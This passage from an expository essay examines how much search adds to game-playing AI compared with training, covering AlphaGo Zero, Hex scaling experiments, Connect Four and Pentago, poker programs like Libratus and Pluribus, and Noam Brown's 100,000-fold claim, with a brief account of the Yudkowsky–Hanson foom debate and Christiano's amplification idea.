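A network that had never learned from search would be a fairer example of pure intuition. The nearest case in Go is AlphaGo's human-trained policy network, which has a rating of 1,517. The self-play version beat it in more than 80% of games, which suggests a rating of at least about 1,750. AlphaGo Zero's raw network is rated about 1,300 points above that estimate. Search during training can't account for the whole difference, because AlphaGo Zero's network was also much larger, had a better design and learned from more games.

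The network's design alone had a large effect on playing strength. Silver and colleagues trained four kinds of network on the same 2 million games and put each into AlphaGo Zero's search. Replacing AlphaGo Lee's plain layers with residual ones, which have shortcuts between layers, added over 600 Elo points. Merging the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. These gains were measured with search, so they don't transfer directly to the raw network, but they show how little one can infer about any single change by comparing two programs that differ in several ways.

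The raw network may also be weaker than a network of its size could be. It was trained to reproduce the distribution of a search's visits, including some to moves that the search was only exploring. In AlphaGo, the network that best guided the search was not the one that played best without it, and the same could be true of AlphaGo Zero. A network trained to win on its own might close part of the gap between playing with and without search.

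The 2,130-point difference probably understates search's total contribution to AlphaGo Zero's strength, because search was also used to train the network. Separating the effects of search in training from those of search in play requires experiments that vary each independently, which other researchers later ran in several games.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson on abrupt progress

AlphaGo Zero quickly became evidence in an older dispute between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson about "foom", their word for a single AI system improving so fast that it overtakes the rest of the world. In Yudkowsky's account, Hanson expected AI to advance through accumulated knowledge of each field and specialised components from many companies. On that view, a system's basic design should matter much less, and no single laboratory should get far ahead.

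Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, argues that Go is evidence against the view that AI progress will be slow and piecemeal. A single laboratory, DeepMind, threw out centuries of human Go knowledge and simplified the program's design, and the program became stronger. In about two years, Go programs went from never having beaten a professional to being far better than all professionals, without any program redesigning itself. Yudkowsky grants that Go is a closed system suited to self-play and that AlphaGo Zero is not a general AI. But he asks why narrow AI should already show such fast gains from simple designs if progress will be slow and piecemeal even with general intelligence.

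Hanson replied that the dispute concerned a wide range of tasks, about as wide as the economy, and that AlphaGo Zero handles only one of them. Computer science has long had simple, general tools that are superhuman at particular jobs, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data. None of them came close to general intelligence, because most practical problems need complicated combinations of many tools. AlphaGo Zero adds one more good tool, which he considered weak evidence for either side.

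This reply has its own weakness. AlphaGo Zero replaced a complicated combination of rollouts, hand-designed inputs and human game records, and outperformed it, so it was more than an addition to the collection. If each such case counts as just one more tool, it is hard to see how any number of them could affect the argument. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, however, Hanson names some evidence that would: large, "lumpy" innovations that make a big difference to a system's performance, and important architectural differences between human and primate brains.

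The two design changes in AlphaGo Zero look like such lumps, each adding about 600 points. They support Yudkowsky's claim that architecture matters. They give less support to the claim that one laboratory can leave the others behind, since the residual layers came from published research on image recognition. Yudkowsky concedes that DeepMind's advantage may have been its chips or its skill in using existing ideas.

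The main difficulty for Yudkowsky's argument is that few tasks in the economy offer everything the program had in Go: the exact rules, perfect simulation of any line of play and a correct verdict at the end of every game. He answers that people had the same rules and still needed centuries, but comparing three days with centuries mostly compares speed. A person playing ten games a day would need over 1,300 years to play the program's 4.9 million games, while Silver and colleagues put humanity's combined experience at "millions of games". The program played much faster than people did, but it did not learn from strikingly fewer games.

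Neither side was arguing specifically about search, and the ratings are mixed evidence on whether deliberation produced a jump. The rating rose by about 2,000 points in the two years between AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Zero. At the earlier pace of one amateur rank, or 230 points, a year, that would have taken almost nine years, if a rank is still worth 230 points at that level. But AlphaGo Zero used less hardware to search during play. A chart in *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) shows AlphaGo Fan consuming over 40,000 watts and AlphaGo Zero a small fraction of that. The gain came from better networks and from using search as a training signal. Performance rose smoothly during training, by a small amount in each round.

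Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, later commented under Yudkowsky's essay that much of it also applied to the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, where a simple architecture with a lot of computation beat more specialised systems. Those models used neither search nor self-play, so if the parallel is right, the common factor is simple designs at large scale rather than deliberation.

### Christiano's reading of the loop

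*AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (Christiano, 2017) focuses more on the method than on the speed of progress. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), describes the training loop in general terms. A fast policy makes quick judgments. A slower procedure calls that policy many times to reach better judgments, a step he calls capability amplification. Training then teaches the fast policy to produce those better judgments directly. As the policy improves, so does the slower procedure, which gives the policy still better judgments to learn from.

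In AlphaGo Zero, the slower procedure is MCTS. Christiano proposes replacing it with a procedure that suits open-ended questions. A question-answering system could split a question into parts, answer each part and combine the answers, or it could think for longer. The system would then be trained to give the resulting answer directly.

Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function, and nobody knows how to write one that captures everything people care about. Amplification is appealing for alignment because it needs only a starting policy that is close to aligned and a way to improve it that preserves the alignment. Christiano does not think MCTS would preserve alignment if a program used it to pursue a simple goal in the real world. He believes thinking longer might, and he considered designing such a procedure a problem that researchers could already study.

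One commenter objected that a game of Go always ends with a winner, so the result helps correct the network's estimates even if both players move badly. A system that thinks longer about an open question gets no such correction from its thinking, so its errors could carry over into the next round of training. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" in this respect and more likely to be stable than his scheme in general.

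Yudkowsky raised another objection in an essay for MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He argued that people understand MCTS and know that they can iterate it. For amplification, they would need to know that many calls to an aligned policy add up to an aligned whole, and in general this is false. Each call may do its small job correctly without representing what the larger computation is for. AlphaGo Zero shows that repeated amplification and training can produce great skill where a correct score exists, but it doesn't test Christiano's further assumption about alignment.

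## Trading training for search in Hex

AlphaGo Zero's ratings compare one trained network with and without search, so they do not show how much more training would have made up for switching the search off. Measuring that requires giving many networks different amounts of training and testing each with several sizes of search. Jones, an independent researcher, did this for Hex in 2021.

### The game and the experiment

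Hex players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells, each trying to connect their own two edges. Jones chose the game because a larger board makes it harder without changing the rules. A 3×3 board has 9 cells, and a 9×9 board has 81. MoHex also plays perfectly on these boards, which provides a fixed point of comparison that full-size Go and chess lack.

Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero models, with networks of different sizes, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Each run saved snapshots of its network, 2,800 in total across all runs, so a single run supplied players with many different amounts of training. The agents searched 64 nodes per move during training and in the matches that measured the effect of training. They searched from 1 to 512 nodes per move in the matches that measured the effect of search.

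### What more training adds

For each board size, Jones picked the strongest agent at each level of train-time compute. With very little training, these agents play no better than random. Their ratings then rise in an almost straight line against the logarithm of compute, until they level off at perfect play. Along that line, every tenfold increase in train-time compute adds about 500 Elo points, whatever the board size.

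Each step in board size, for example from 7×7 to 8×8, multiplies the train-time compute needed for perfect play by about seven, so the six steps from 3×3 to 9×9 multiply it by nearly 120,000. The paper's main result is that this pattern is regular enough for experiments on small boards, which need little compute, to predict fairly well how much compute a larger board will need.

Jones also wanted to know whether strength would rise suddenly at some amount of compute or some board size. A sudden rise might have meant that the agents had discovered a key idea about the game. In the experiments, strength changed smoothly with both compute and board size.

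Smooth growth in Elo is still fast growth in another sense. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, restate such results in terms of a playing strength γ, defined so that player i scores on average

γᵢ/(γᵢ + γⱼ)

against player j. A player's Elo rating is then 400·log₁₀ γ. If the rating rises by k points for every tenfold increase in compute C, it follows that γ grows in proportion to C^(k/400). For Hex, k is about 500 and the exponent is about 1.25, so ten times the compute multiplies the odds of winning by about 18.

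A later paper, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), uses this conversion and classes the ratings in Hex and two other games as power laws, in which multiplying the compute multiplies the performance, usually by a smaller factor. In Hex, performance grows by a larger factor than compute, so the same training curve can be described either as steady gains in Elo per tenfold increase in compute or as odds of winning that improve faster than compute grows.

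### Random numbers and other games

Jones summarizes the effect of training more simply by saying that an agent with twice its opponent's compute wins about two games in three. (A gain of 500 points per tenfold increase in compute is about 150 points per doubling, which predicts a slightly higher score of 0.70.) The same rule holds in a very simple game where each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. If one player draws 200 numbers and the other draws 100, each of the 300 is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins two times in three.

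This resemblance might mean that each agent in effect has a pool of strategies whose size is proportional to its compute, and that the agent whose pool contains the best strategy wins. Jones offered the idea tentatively, since the match could be a coincidence, and hoped someone would check it in other games.

Neumann and Gros provide such a check with AlphaZero agents they trained on Connect Four and Pentago. In Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns and try to line up four. In Pentago, they place marbles on a 6×6 board, rotate a quarter of the board after each move, and try to line up five. The agents used 300 simulations per move in both training and rating matches. Neumann and Gros rated 1,326 agents for Connect Four and 714 for Pentago, with six training runs for each setting so that one lucky run would not decide the outcome.

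In both games, ratings again rose linearly with the logarithm of train-time compute until the agents neared perfect play, but the slopes were much lower than in Hex. The table converts each exponent into rating points and into the expected score of a player with twice the opponent's compute.

| Game | Exponent of strength in train-time compute | Elo points per tenfold compute | Score with twice the compute |
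|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | 1.25 | 500 | 0.70 |
| Drawing random numbers | 1 | 400 | 0.67 |
| Connect Four | 0.55 | 220 | 0.59 |
| Pentago | 0.55 | 220 | 0.59 |

The random-number model therefore does not hold for games in general. In Connect Four, doubling the compute helps only as much as drawing 46% more numbers would. Neumann and Gros could not explain the difference from Hex, but they suggest it may come from the games or from the networks. They varied only the width of their networks, while the Hex models varied in both depth and width.

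The linear fit seems to generalize more widely than its slope. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) fits the same kind of line to single-player tasks, after turning the agents' results into simulated two-player games so that the agents can have Elo ratings.

### The exchange rate

A given snapshot plays better with a larger search. Jones found that strength follows a sigmoid, or S-shaped, curve when plotted against the logarithm of the number of nodes. The first few nodes add little, the middle of the range adds a lot, and the gains then fade. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fits a flexible curve to one Hex network's results at smaller searches and accurately predicts its strength at larger ones.

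For each level of playing strength, the combinations of training and search compute that reach it lie on a nearly straight line on logarithmic axes. A tenfold increase in training compute cuts the search compute needed at the same strength by a factor of about fifteen. This trade stops at a search of one node, because the program has to run its network at least once to choose a move.

If a network of fixed size plays with 64 nodes per move, the same network trained ten times longer is equally strong with 64/15, or about 4, nodes. If it trains about 34 times longer, it needs only one node. With a hundred times more training, it would need only 64/225 of a node, but one node is the minimum, so the extra training makes the one-node player stronger than the original 64-node player.

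Raising the search from 64 nodes to 512 replaces about a sixfold increase in training. If the same rate holds over the whole range, going from 1 node to 512 replaces roughly a 200-fold increase.

The network size has to stay fixed in this example because the rate applies to computation rather than to nodes. If part of the tenfold increase in training went into a network four times as large, each node would take four times as much computation, and a fifteenth of the old computation would be enough for only one node instead of four.

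In logarithms, a factor of 15 is 10^1.18, so one order of magnitude of train-time compute replaces 1.18 orders of test-time compute. Dividing the other way, one order of test-time compute replaces 1/1.18, or about 0.85, of an order of train-time compute. Ten times the search is thus worth about seven times the training. (Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* cites the Hex result in support of a range of 0.5 to 1 for language models.)

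The rate compares factors, and the amounts they multiply are very different, so a rate close to one doesn't mean that search and training need similar amounts of extra compute. Suppose a program searches 50 nodes per move and its training used as much compute as a million such moves. Raising the search to 500 nodes adds the compute of nine old moves to every new one. Gaining the same strength through training takes seven times the training compute, which adds the equivalent of six million old moves at once. More search uses less extra compute for roughly the first 670,000 moves, and more training uses less after that.

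### Optimizing one position or all of them

Jones had expected test-time compute to be much cheaper than train-time compute, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. Jones's explanation is that a search needs to optimize only for the current position, while training has to optimize the network over the whole distribution of possible positions, most of which will never come up in a particular game.

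This explains well why improving one move by search takes so little computation compared with training. It does not by itself explain why the exchange rate should be constant. A constant rate does follow if ratings rise in a straight line against the logarithm of each budget, with T for train-time compute and S for test-time compute:

Elo = a·log T + b·log S + a constant.

If log T rises by 1, log S has to fall by a/b to keep the rating the same. The Hex rate gives an a/b of about 1.18, so a tenfold increase in training adds slightly more strength than a tenfold increase in search. But the rate can be constant only where the rating rises linearly with both log T and log S, and in Hex both curves flatten out.

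Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, replicated and extended the Hex experiments for the research group Epoch AI and found that the rate at which train-time compute replaces test-time compute changes with the agent's strength. They replaced the two straight lines with S-shaped curves, one for training and one for the number of nodes, and fitted them to models trained in a consistent way. Among weak agents, one order of magnitude of train-time compute replaces slightly more than 1.6 orders of test-time compute, or a factor of about 40. Among strong agents, 1.6 orders of train-time compute replace only 1.1 orders of test-time compute.

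One order of magnitude of test-time compute replaces about 0.6 orders of magnitude of training compute for weak agents and about 1.5 for strong ones. The original figure of 0.85 is probably best read as an average over agents of different strengths.

Search becomes relatively more valuable because training reaches its limit sooner. Above a rating of about −500, where an agent wins roughly one game in 19 against a perfect player, a larger network is no longer enough, and the agent needs more search nodes to improve. At perfect play the trade disappears, and a single combination of training and search minimizes both budgets. This last stage depends on programs being able to reach perfect play, as they can on small Hex boards. It is unclear whether anything similar happens in games where programs are far from perfect play.

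AlphaZero's training compute is itself mostly search. Neumann and Gros estimate that their programs ran the network about 2,000 times to generate data for each step in which it learned. The trade in Hex is therefore largely between searching many positions in advance, with the results stored in a network, and searching one position when it arises.

### Beyond small Hex boards

The exchange rate was measured in one game, on boards with at most 81 cells, compared with 361 points on a Go board. It also reflects one training recipe, in which every network learned from 64-node searches. A larger search in training would have given each network better moves to imitate but used more compute per position, and the best balance between move quality and compute may depend on how the finished agent will play.

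Training recipes can differ a lot in efficiency. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Building AlphaGo from scratch*, the roboticist Eric Jang credits KataGo, an open-source Go program from 2020, with a 40-fold reduction in the compute needed to train a very strong player. A reduction like this would leave the exchange rate between training and search unchanged only if it divided every amount of training compute by the same factor.

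*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) measures how search scales on a full-size board, using several KataGo networks of different strengths at different numbers of visits. Ratings rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of visits, and the lines for weaker and stronger networks are nearly parallel. A network that is better without search therefore keeps about the same lead at any given number of visits, and a weaker network can catch up by multiplying its visits by a roughly constant factor.

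These are the conditions that search must meet for a constant exchange rate between training and search, and they hold over a much wider range than in Hex. They do not give the rate, because the comparison is between networks rather than amounts of training compute.

For the strongest KataGo network in that comparison, 8 playouts per move (KataGo's term for simulations) add about 325 Elo points to play without search, and 512 playouts add about 1,762. The gain is about 110 points per doubling for the first three doublings and 240 for the next six. The slow start resembles the lower end of the sigmoid in Hex, but the gains show no sign of leveling off by 512 playouts. The size of the gain is less certain, because the ratings come from games between related networks.

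A chess program trained on a limited budget gained less from each doubling of simulations per move. According to *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), it was rated 1,658 without search and 3,251 with 100,000 simulations per move, an average gain of about 96 points per doubling. The comparison with KataGo is inexact because the chess test included far larger searches and chess has draws.

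### A large network or a large search

During play, one can also choose between running a large network a few times and running a small one many times. Neumann and Gros tested this choice on Connect Four in an appendix. They took networks trained until they stopped improving and gave each the same test-time compute per move, so a network that needed ten times as much compute per evaluation got a tenth of the simulations.

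Larger networks played better despite their smaller searches, but only up to a certain size, which was greater when the budget per move was larger. With a generous budget, strength followed a power law in network size for all but the largest networks. The exponent was well below the 0.88 measured when every network had 300 simulations, which makes sense because the smallest networks now had up to a hundred times as many simulations as the largest.

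Neumann and Gros think this power law may be related to the trade between training and search in Hex. The Hex experiment measured how much search a longer or larger training run can replace. In the Connect Four experiment, all the networks had as much training as they could use, so it measured how best to divide a fixed compute budget for each move between network size and search. The best network was large enough to judge positions well but small enough to leave time for a search.

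The same consideration may explain why DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero used networks that seem too small for the amount of compute used to train them. In Connect Four and Pentago, the best network size grows as about the 0.62 power of training compute, so ten times the compute calls for a network about four times as large. If this rule also held for Go and chess, the DeepMind networks would have been up to a hundred times too small.

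Neumann and Gros caution that those games are far more complex and that DeepMind used a different type of network. They also point out that a small network has an advantage when each move has a time limit. A network that is too small when judged by training alone may be about right for a program that must run it thousands of times per move.

### Common and rare positions

Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, later counted how often each position occurred in the networks' training games. In Connect Four and Pentago, the frequency of the nth most common position was roughly proportional to 1/n^α, with α between 0.8 and 1. This is Zipf's law, which also describes how often words occur in a language. If α is 1, the thousandth most common position occurs a thousandth as often as the most common one.

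The law arises mainly because every game passes through one of a few opening positions, and the number of possible positions multiplies with each move after that. Even games with random moves produce a similar distribution.

Networks of all sizes evaluated the common positions more accurately than the rare ones, and larger networks were more accurate overall. This is surprising because the common positions are harder. They come early in the game and have more possible continuations, so a program that solves Connect Four by search takes far longer to evaluate them. The frequency of a position apparently affects accuracy more than its difficulty does.

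To test whether the distribution of positions affects how strength grows with network size, Neumann and Gros varied how randomly the finished agents chose their moves. The exponent of Zipf's law and the exponent for network size changed together, even where the added randomness did not make the agents' moves worse. This suggests that the distribution of positions influences the scaling law, although the relation between the exponents was not the simple one that a theory of language models had predicted.

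These results add detail to the idea that training covers a whole distribution while search covers one position. A network gets plenty of practice in the opening, where search has the most trouble. Most later positions are too rare for the network to have learned individually, but they have fewer continuations, so a search can examine a larger share of them. If this is right, part of what search contributes is hard to replace by training, because training seldom visits the positions involved. The experiments used 300 simulations throughout and did not test this directly.

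In some games the distribution has a different shape, and extra training compute can make agents weaker. Oware, a game of capturing seeds, and checkers both tend to end with few pieces left on the board. The number of possible positions therefore grows and then shrinks over the course of a game, so many of the most common positions are endings. In both games, agents became stronger as their networks grew to a certain size, then weaker as the networks grew further.

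In Oware, the largest networks evaluated endings better than smaller networks did, but openings worse. They had learned the openings but lost some of that knowledge as training went on. Neumann and Gros suggest that the value of an opening keeps changing as the players improve, while the value of an ending is nearly fixed, so what a network learns about endings lasts longer. The evidence is weaker for checkers, where endings are mixed more gradually into the distribution of positions.

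This is a bad exchange for the player, because even a search without a trained policy can usually find the best move when only a few pieces remain. The largest Oware networks used their capacity on positions that search handles easily, at the expense of those where a good policy would help search most. Different training settings produced stronger Oware agents, so the decline is not a fixed property of the game. But under the original settings, larger networks past the turning point need more search to play equally well, so no exchange rate applies there.

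## Poker and the claim that search equals a 100,000-fold larger model

In Hex, Go and chess, both players see the whole position, so a search can start from the current board and ignore other ways the game could have gone. Poker players can't see each other's cards, so a search has to consider those alternatives, and for years most poker programs relied on strategies computed almost entirely in advance. Noam Brown, then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, measured how much search improves such a strategy and compared the gain to making the model about 100,000 times larger. He later used the comparison to argue for giving language models more test-time compute.

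### Why hidden cards break tree search

MCTS assumes that every position has a value. A poker player doesn't know the exact position, because the opponent's cards are hidden. The value of a bet depends on which cards the opponent probably holds, which the player has to infer from how the opponent would have played each possible hand up to that point. The bet's value also depends on how often the player makes the same bet with other cards, since opponents will call a player who always bluffs.

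*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) illustrates the problem with a game called Coin Toss. Player 1 sees how a coin lands, but player 2 doesn't. Player 1 can sell the coin, which on average earns 50 cents if it landed heads and loses 50 cents if it landed tails. Otherwise, player 1 plays, and player 2 has to guess how the coin landed. Player 1 loses a dollar if the guess is correct and wins a dollar if it's wrong.

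If player 2 always guesses heads, player 1 sells when the coin lands heads, plays when it lands tails, and averages 75 cents. If player 2 always guesses tails, player 1 averages 25 cents. Player 2 does best by guessing heads 25% of the time and tails 75%. Playing is then worth the same as selling whichever way the coin lands, and player 1 averages zero.

Swapping the selling prices makes tails the lucky side. Player 2 should then guess heads 75% of the time, although the part of the game where player 2 guesses hasn't changed. A search that starts from player 2's decision would examine the same tree in both versions, so it can't arrive at a different answer for each.

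A good strategy in such a game mixes its actions so that no opponent can take advantage of it. Researchers usually measure a strategy's quality by its exploitability, which is how much more it loses than perfect play would, each against the opponent that best counters it. Perfect play therefore has an exploitability of zero. In poker, the unit is thousandths of a big blind (a forced bet at the start of each hand) per hand.

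### Solving a subgame

Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10^161 decision points, far too many to solve directly. Programs instead solve a smaller version of the game that allows only certain bet sizes and sorts similar hands into groups called buckets. The solution, called the blueprint, has the same role as the policy in Go, but it is a table of probabilities rather than a neural network.

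Subgame solving improves the blueprint during play. Brown and his adviser, Tuomas Sandholm, used it in their program Libratus, and their paper *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* describes the following steps.

1. Before the match, the program computes the blueprint by playing against itself. For every decision it keeps track of how much better each action would have done than its current mix of actions, and it shifts towards the actions that would have done better.
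2. In the first two of the four betting rounds, it usually plays the blueprint, which is very detailed there.
3. In the third round, it builds a finer model of the rest of the hand, with no two hands in the same bucket.
4. For each hand that the opponent might hold, it uses the blueprint to estimate how much that hand should earn from this point.
5. It adds an artificial choice at the start of the model. The opponent gets a random hand and may either take the estimated amount and stop, or play on.
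6. It solves this model and plays the resulting strategy.
7. If the opponent bets an amount that the model lacks, it adds the bet and solves the rest of the hand again.

The artificial choice in step 5 keeps the opponent from exploiting the change of strategy. If a new strategy let the opponent get more with some hand than the estimated amount for that hand, an opponent holding it would play on, so the solver has to find a strategy that avoids this.

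An older method, called unsafe subgame solving, leaves out this choice and assumes that the opponent has followed the blueprint so far. Suppose the blueprint for Coin Toss has player 1 play 75% of the time with heads and 50% of the time with tails. When player 1 plays, the coin is then heads 60% of the time, so the unsafe solver has player 2 always guess heads. Player 1 can respond by always selling with heads and always playing with tails, which earns an average of 75 cents. Player 1 could average at most 50 cents against player 2's blueprint strategy, so the search made player 2's strategy worse, even though it optimized correctly for its assumption.

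Step 4 takes its estimates from the blueprint, which can give good estimates even if it is a poor strategy. In one small poker game, the first player loses 37 thousandths of a big blind per hand under perfect play. Brown and Sandholm solved a version 0.02% of the size, and the resulting strategy for the first player could lose 112 thousandths. Yet the same solution estimated the loss under perfect play at 35, close to the true 37. They also prove that if the estimates are off by at most Δ, the exploitability of a version of this method is at most 2Δ above the lowest that any change within the subgames could achieve.

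Such a search has to consider every hand the players might hold, and Hold'em has only 1,326 combinations of two private cards. In the 2025 Latent Space interview *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, Brown explains that these methods stop working in Stratego, where 40 hidden pieces can be arranged in close to 40 factorial ways.

### Claudico and Libratus

In spring 2015, Carnegie Mellon's program Claudico played 80,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em against four leading professionals. Ganzfried, who built Claudico with Brown and Sandholm, reports in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (2015) that it lost by 9.16 big blinds per 100 hands. The loss was significant at the 90% level but not at the 95% level. The university's article, *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* (Spice and Watts, 2015), called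 the result a statistical tie.

Claudico's blueprint had taken several months to compute on 961 processor cores. Some of Claudico's worst hands came from bets that its model didn't include, which it rounded to a nearby size. In one hand, this rounding left it with a strategy for a much smaller pot. It folded after putting in about half of its chips, even though a 25% chance of winning would have justified a call and it had about a 33% chance against the opponent's actual hand.

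In a lecture for Stanford's CS25 seminar, Brown described the poker programs of this period as lookup tables that acted almost instantly, while the professionals might think for five minutes over a difficult decision. This description oversimplifies Claudico, which already solved the last betting round during play, using a form of unsafe subgame solving. Doug Polk, one of its opponents, told Ganzfried that he considered this the strongest part of its game.

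In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands against four professionals, two of whom had also faced Claudico. It won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands and beat each of the four individually. The result was significant at the 99.98% level if hands are treated as independent. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* gives the final lead as $1,766,250 in chips.

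The swing of almost 24 big blinds per 100 hands between the two matches was not due to search alone. Claudico also used some search, Libratus had a better blueprint, and each night Libratus computed responses to bet sizes that its opponents had used often. Matches against Baby Tartanian8, the strongest earlier program and also by Brown and Sandholm, give a cleaner comparison.

| Version of Libratus | Result against Baby Tartanian8 (thousandths of a big blind per hand) |
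|---|---|
| Blueprint alone | −8 ± 15 |
| Blueprint without its low-probability actions | 18 ± 21 |
| Subgame solving, with only Baby Tartanian8's bet sizes | 59 ± 28 |
| Subgame solving as in the match against humans | 63 ± 28 |

Search gained 71 over the plain blueprint and 45 over the improved one. These gains have wide margins of error, but they are large compared with the 12 and 24 by which Baby Tartanian8 had beaten the next two programs. Without search, Libratus was about as good as the best program of the previous year.

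### Pluribus and Hanabi

Libratus always searched to the end of the hand. DeepStack, which another group developed at the same time, stopped its search before the end of the hand in the first two betting rounds and used a neural network to estimate the values from there, much as AlphaGo Zero does. In 2019 Brown and Sandholm's next program, Pluribus, also searched only a few moves ahead, and played against five opponents instead of one. It beat professionals including Darren Elias, a four-time World Poker Tour champion (Fortune, 2019).

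In the Stanford lecture, Brown says that Pluribus cost less than $150 in cloud computing to train and played on 28 CPU cores. He concludes that search can greatly reduce training costs, and that the same program would have been possible 20 years earlier if anyone had known how to write it. Pluribus needed far less computing than Claudico, which took months on a supercomputer, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the saving came from search and how much from better training algorithms.

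Search also helps when players with hidden information cooperate. In the card game Hanabi, players see each other's cards but not their own, and they share a limited number of hints. A player who departs from the agreed policy may confuse the others, who read meaning into every move. In *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games* (Lerer, Hu and colleagues, 2019), one player searches, assuming that everyone else keeps to the agreed policy. In a version that takes more computation, all players run the same search. The paper's best program averaged 24.61 points out of 25, compared with a previous best of 24.08, so it lost less than half as many points on average.

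### Where the figure of 100,000 comes from

Brown's figure comes from a plot of exploitability against the number of buckets, which he compares to the number of parameters in a model. In the Stanford lecture he says that about 100 times as many buckets cut exploitability in half, while search cut it by a factor of about seven. He extends the line for play without search down to the exploitability reached with search, and concludes that "just adding search was the equivalent of scaling things up by about 100,000x". In the first three or four years of his doctorate he had scaled his models up by about 100 times.

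He also explains why others had not put more effort into search. The annual competition between poker programs limited computation during play, search made experiments slow and expensive, and people might have expected only a tenfold gain from it.

In *RL for LLMs*, a 2026 lecture, Brown says the plot comes from a medium-sized poker game and cites the 2017 paper on subgame solving. That paper tests three simplified games, small enough for exploitability to be calculated exactly. Two end after the second betting round (the flop), and the other ends after the third (the turn). The table compares a 200-bucket blueprint, a much larger blueprint, and the 200-bucket blueprint with the search variant that worked best in most of the tests.

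| Game | 200 buckets | Larger blueprint | 200 buckets with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small flop game | 88.7 | 9.1 (30,000 buckets) | 9.6 |
| Large flop game | 283.7 | 41.4 (30,000 buckets) | 49.1 |
| Turn game | 684.6 | 345.5 (20,000 buckets) | 113.3 |

(The later paper on Libratus prints figures for the small flop game that are ten times as large, but the ratios between methods are the same.)

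Brown's description fits only the turn game. In that game, using 100 times as many buckets halves exploitability, while search reduces it by a factor of six. If each further 100-fold increase also halved exploitability, matching search would take about 180,000 times as many buckets, which roughly agrees with his figure.

The flop games need no such extrapolation, because their largest blueprints are slightly better than the small blueprint with search. If we interpolate between the sizes that Brown and Sandholm tested, adding search to the small blueprint helps as much as giving it about 140 times as many buckets in the small flop game and about 110 times as many in the large one. These gains are big, but about a thousand times smaller than the claimed 100,000-fold gain.

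The difference comes mostly from how much a larger blueprint helps in each game. Search reduces exploitability by a factor of nine in the small flop game, more than in the turn game, but far fewer extra buckets would match that reduction because adding buckets works well in the flop game. In the turn game, adding buckets helps little, so matching any sizable improvement requires multiplying their number by an enormous factor.

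The straight line also can't hold for very large blueprints. The turn game has 55,190,538 distinct situations on the turn for each sequence of bets. A blueprint with one bucket for each, or 276,000 times the original 200, would lose nothing by grouping hands and, if solved fully, would have an exploitability of zero. The straight line predicts about 107 at that size, only slightly better than the small blueprint with search. The real curve must therefore fall much faster somewhere between 20,000 and 55 million buckets, so the true factor could be well below 180,000.

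The comparison also leaves out the computation that the search uses during play, and the number of buckets doesn't measure training compute. The 100,000-fold figure is how much larger a table would have to be to match search, which is a different quantity from the rate at which training compute can replace search compute in Hex.

The notes to the 2025 interview give a lower range. In their own summary, Latent Space's hosts wrote that one unit of test-time compute replaces a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in model size, but they gave no calculation. Brown did not offer this range as a correction of his earlier figure.

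### The same claim for Go

In the Stanford lecture, Brown applies the argument to AlphaGo Zero, whose raw network is rated 2,130 Elo points below the full program. He says that, as a rough rule of thumb, gaining 120 points requires doubling either the model size and training or the amount of search. He concludes that the raw network would need about 100,000 times the model size and training to match the full program.

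At 120 points per doubling, 2,130 points take 17.75 doublings, or a factor of about 220,000, so Brown's figure of 100,000 is somewhat low by his own rule. But the result depends heavily on the assumed gain per doubling, as the rates from other games show.

| Assumption | Factor by which training would have to grow |
|---|---|
| 120 points per doubling (Brown's rule for Go) | 220,000 |
| 500 points per tenfold increase (Hex) | 18,000 |
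| 220 points per tenfold increase (Connect Four and Pentago) | 5 billion |

The uncertain size of the rating gap matters almost as much. At 120 points per doubling, a gap of 1,800 points would require a factor of about 33,000, while a gap of 1,000 points would require a factor of only about 320.

Another estimate doesn't use ratings. Under Brown's rule, doubling the search helps as much as doubling the model and its training, so a search of 10,000 to 20,000 evaluations per move would replace a 10,000- to 20,000-fold increase in both. That is at most a tenth of the 220,000 that follows from the same rule and the rating gap. The estimates differ because AlphaGo Zero's search gained about 150 to 160 rating points per doubling, not 120. In Hex, ten times the search replaces about seven times the training. At that rate, the same search would replace only about a 2,500- to 4,500-fold increase in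 training.

These factors also measure different things. The rates from Hex, Connect Four and Pentago refer to training compute, while Brown talks about scaling up both the model and its training. If that means a network 100,000 times larger that also learns from 100,000 times as many positions, training would take about ten billion times as much compute.

All these estimates extend a trend far beyond the networks that produced it. A much larger Go network without search might keep improving at a steady rate, or it might level off, like the strongest Hex agents, which needed more search to improve. Brown said in the lecture that nobody had yet built a Go network that could beat top humans without search, so the upper part of the trend line had no data points.

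## Chess networks that play without search

Brown knew of no Go network that could beat top humans without search, but chess has a network that comes close. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the evaluations of the chess engine Stockfish. In blitz games (a few minutes per player) against people on the website Lichess, it reached a rating of 2,895, which is grandmaster level, without exploring any line of play before moving. But it learned from billions of searches, and programs that search still beat it by a wide margin, so the result does not show that a good enough network can do without deliberation.

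### Three ways to learn from Stockfish

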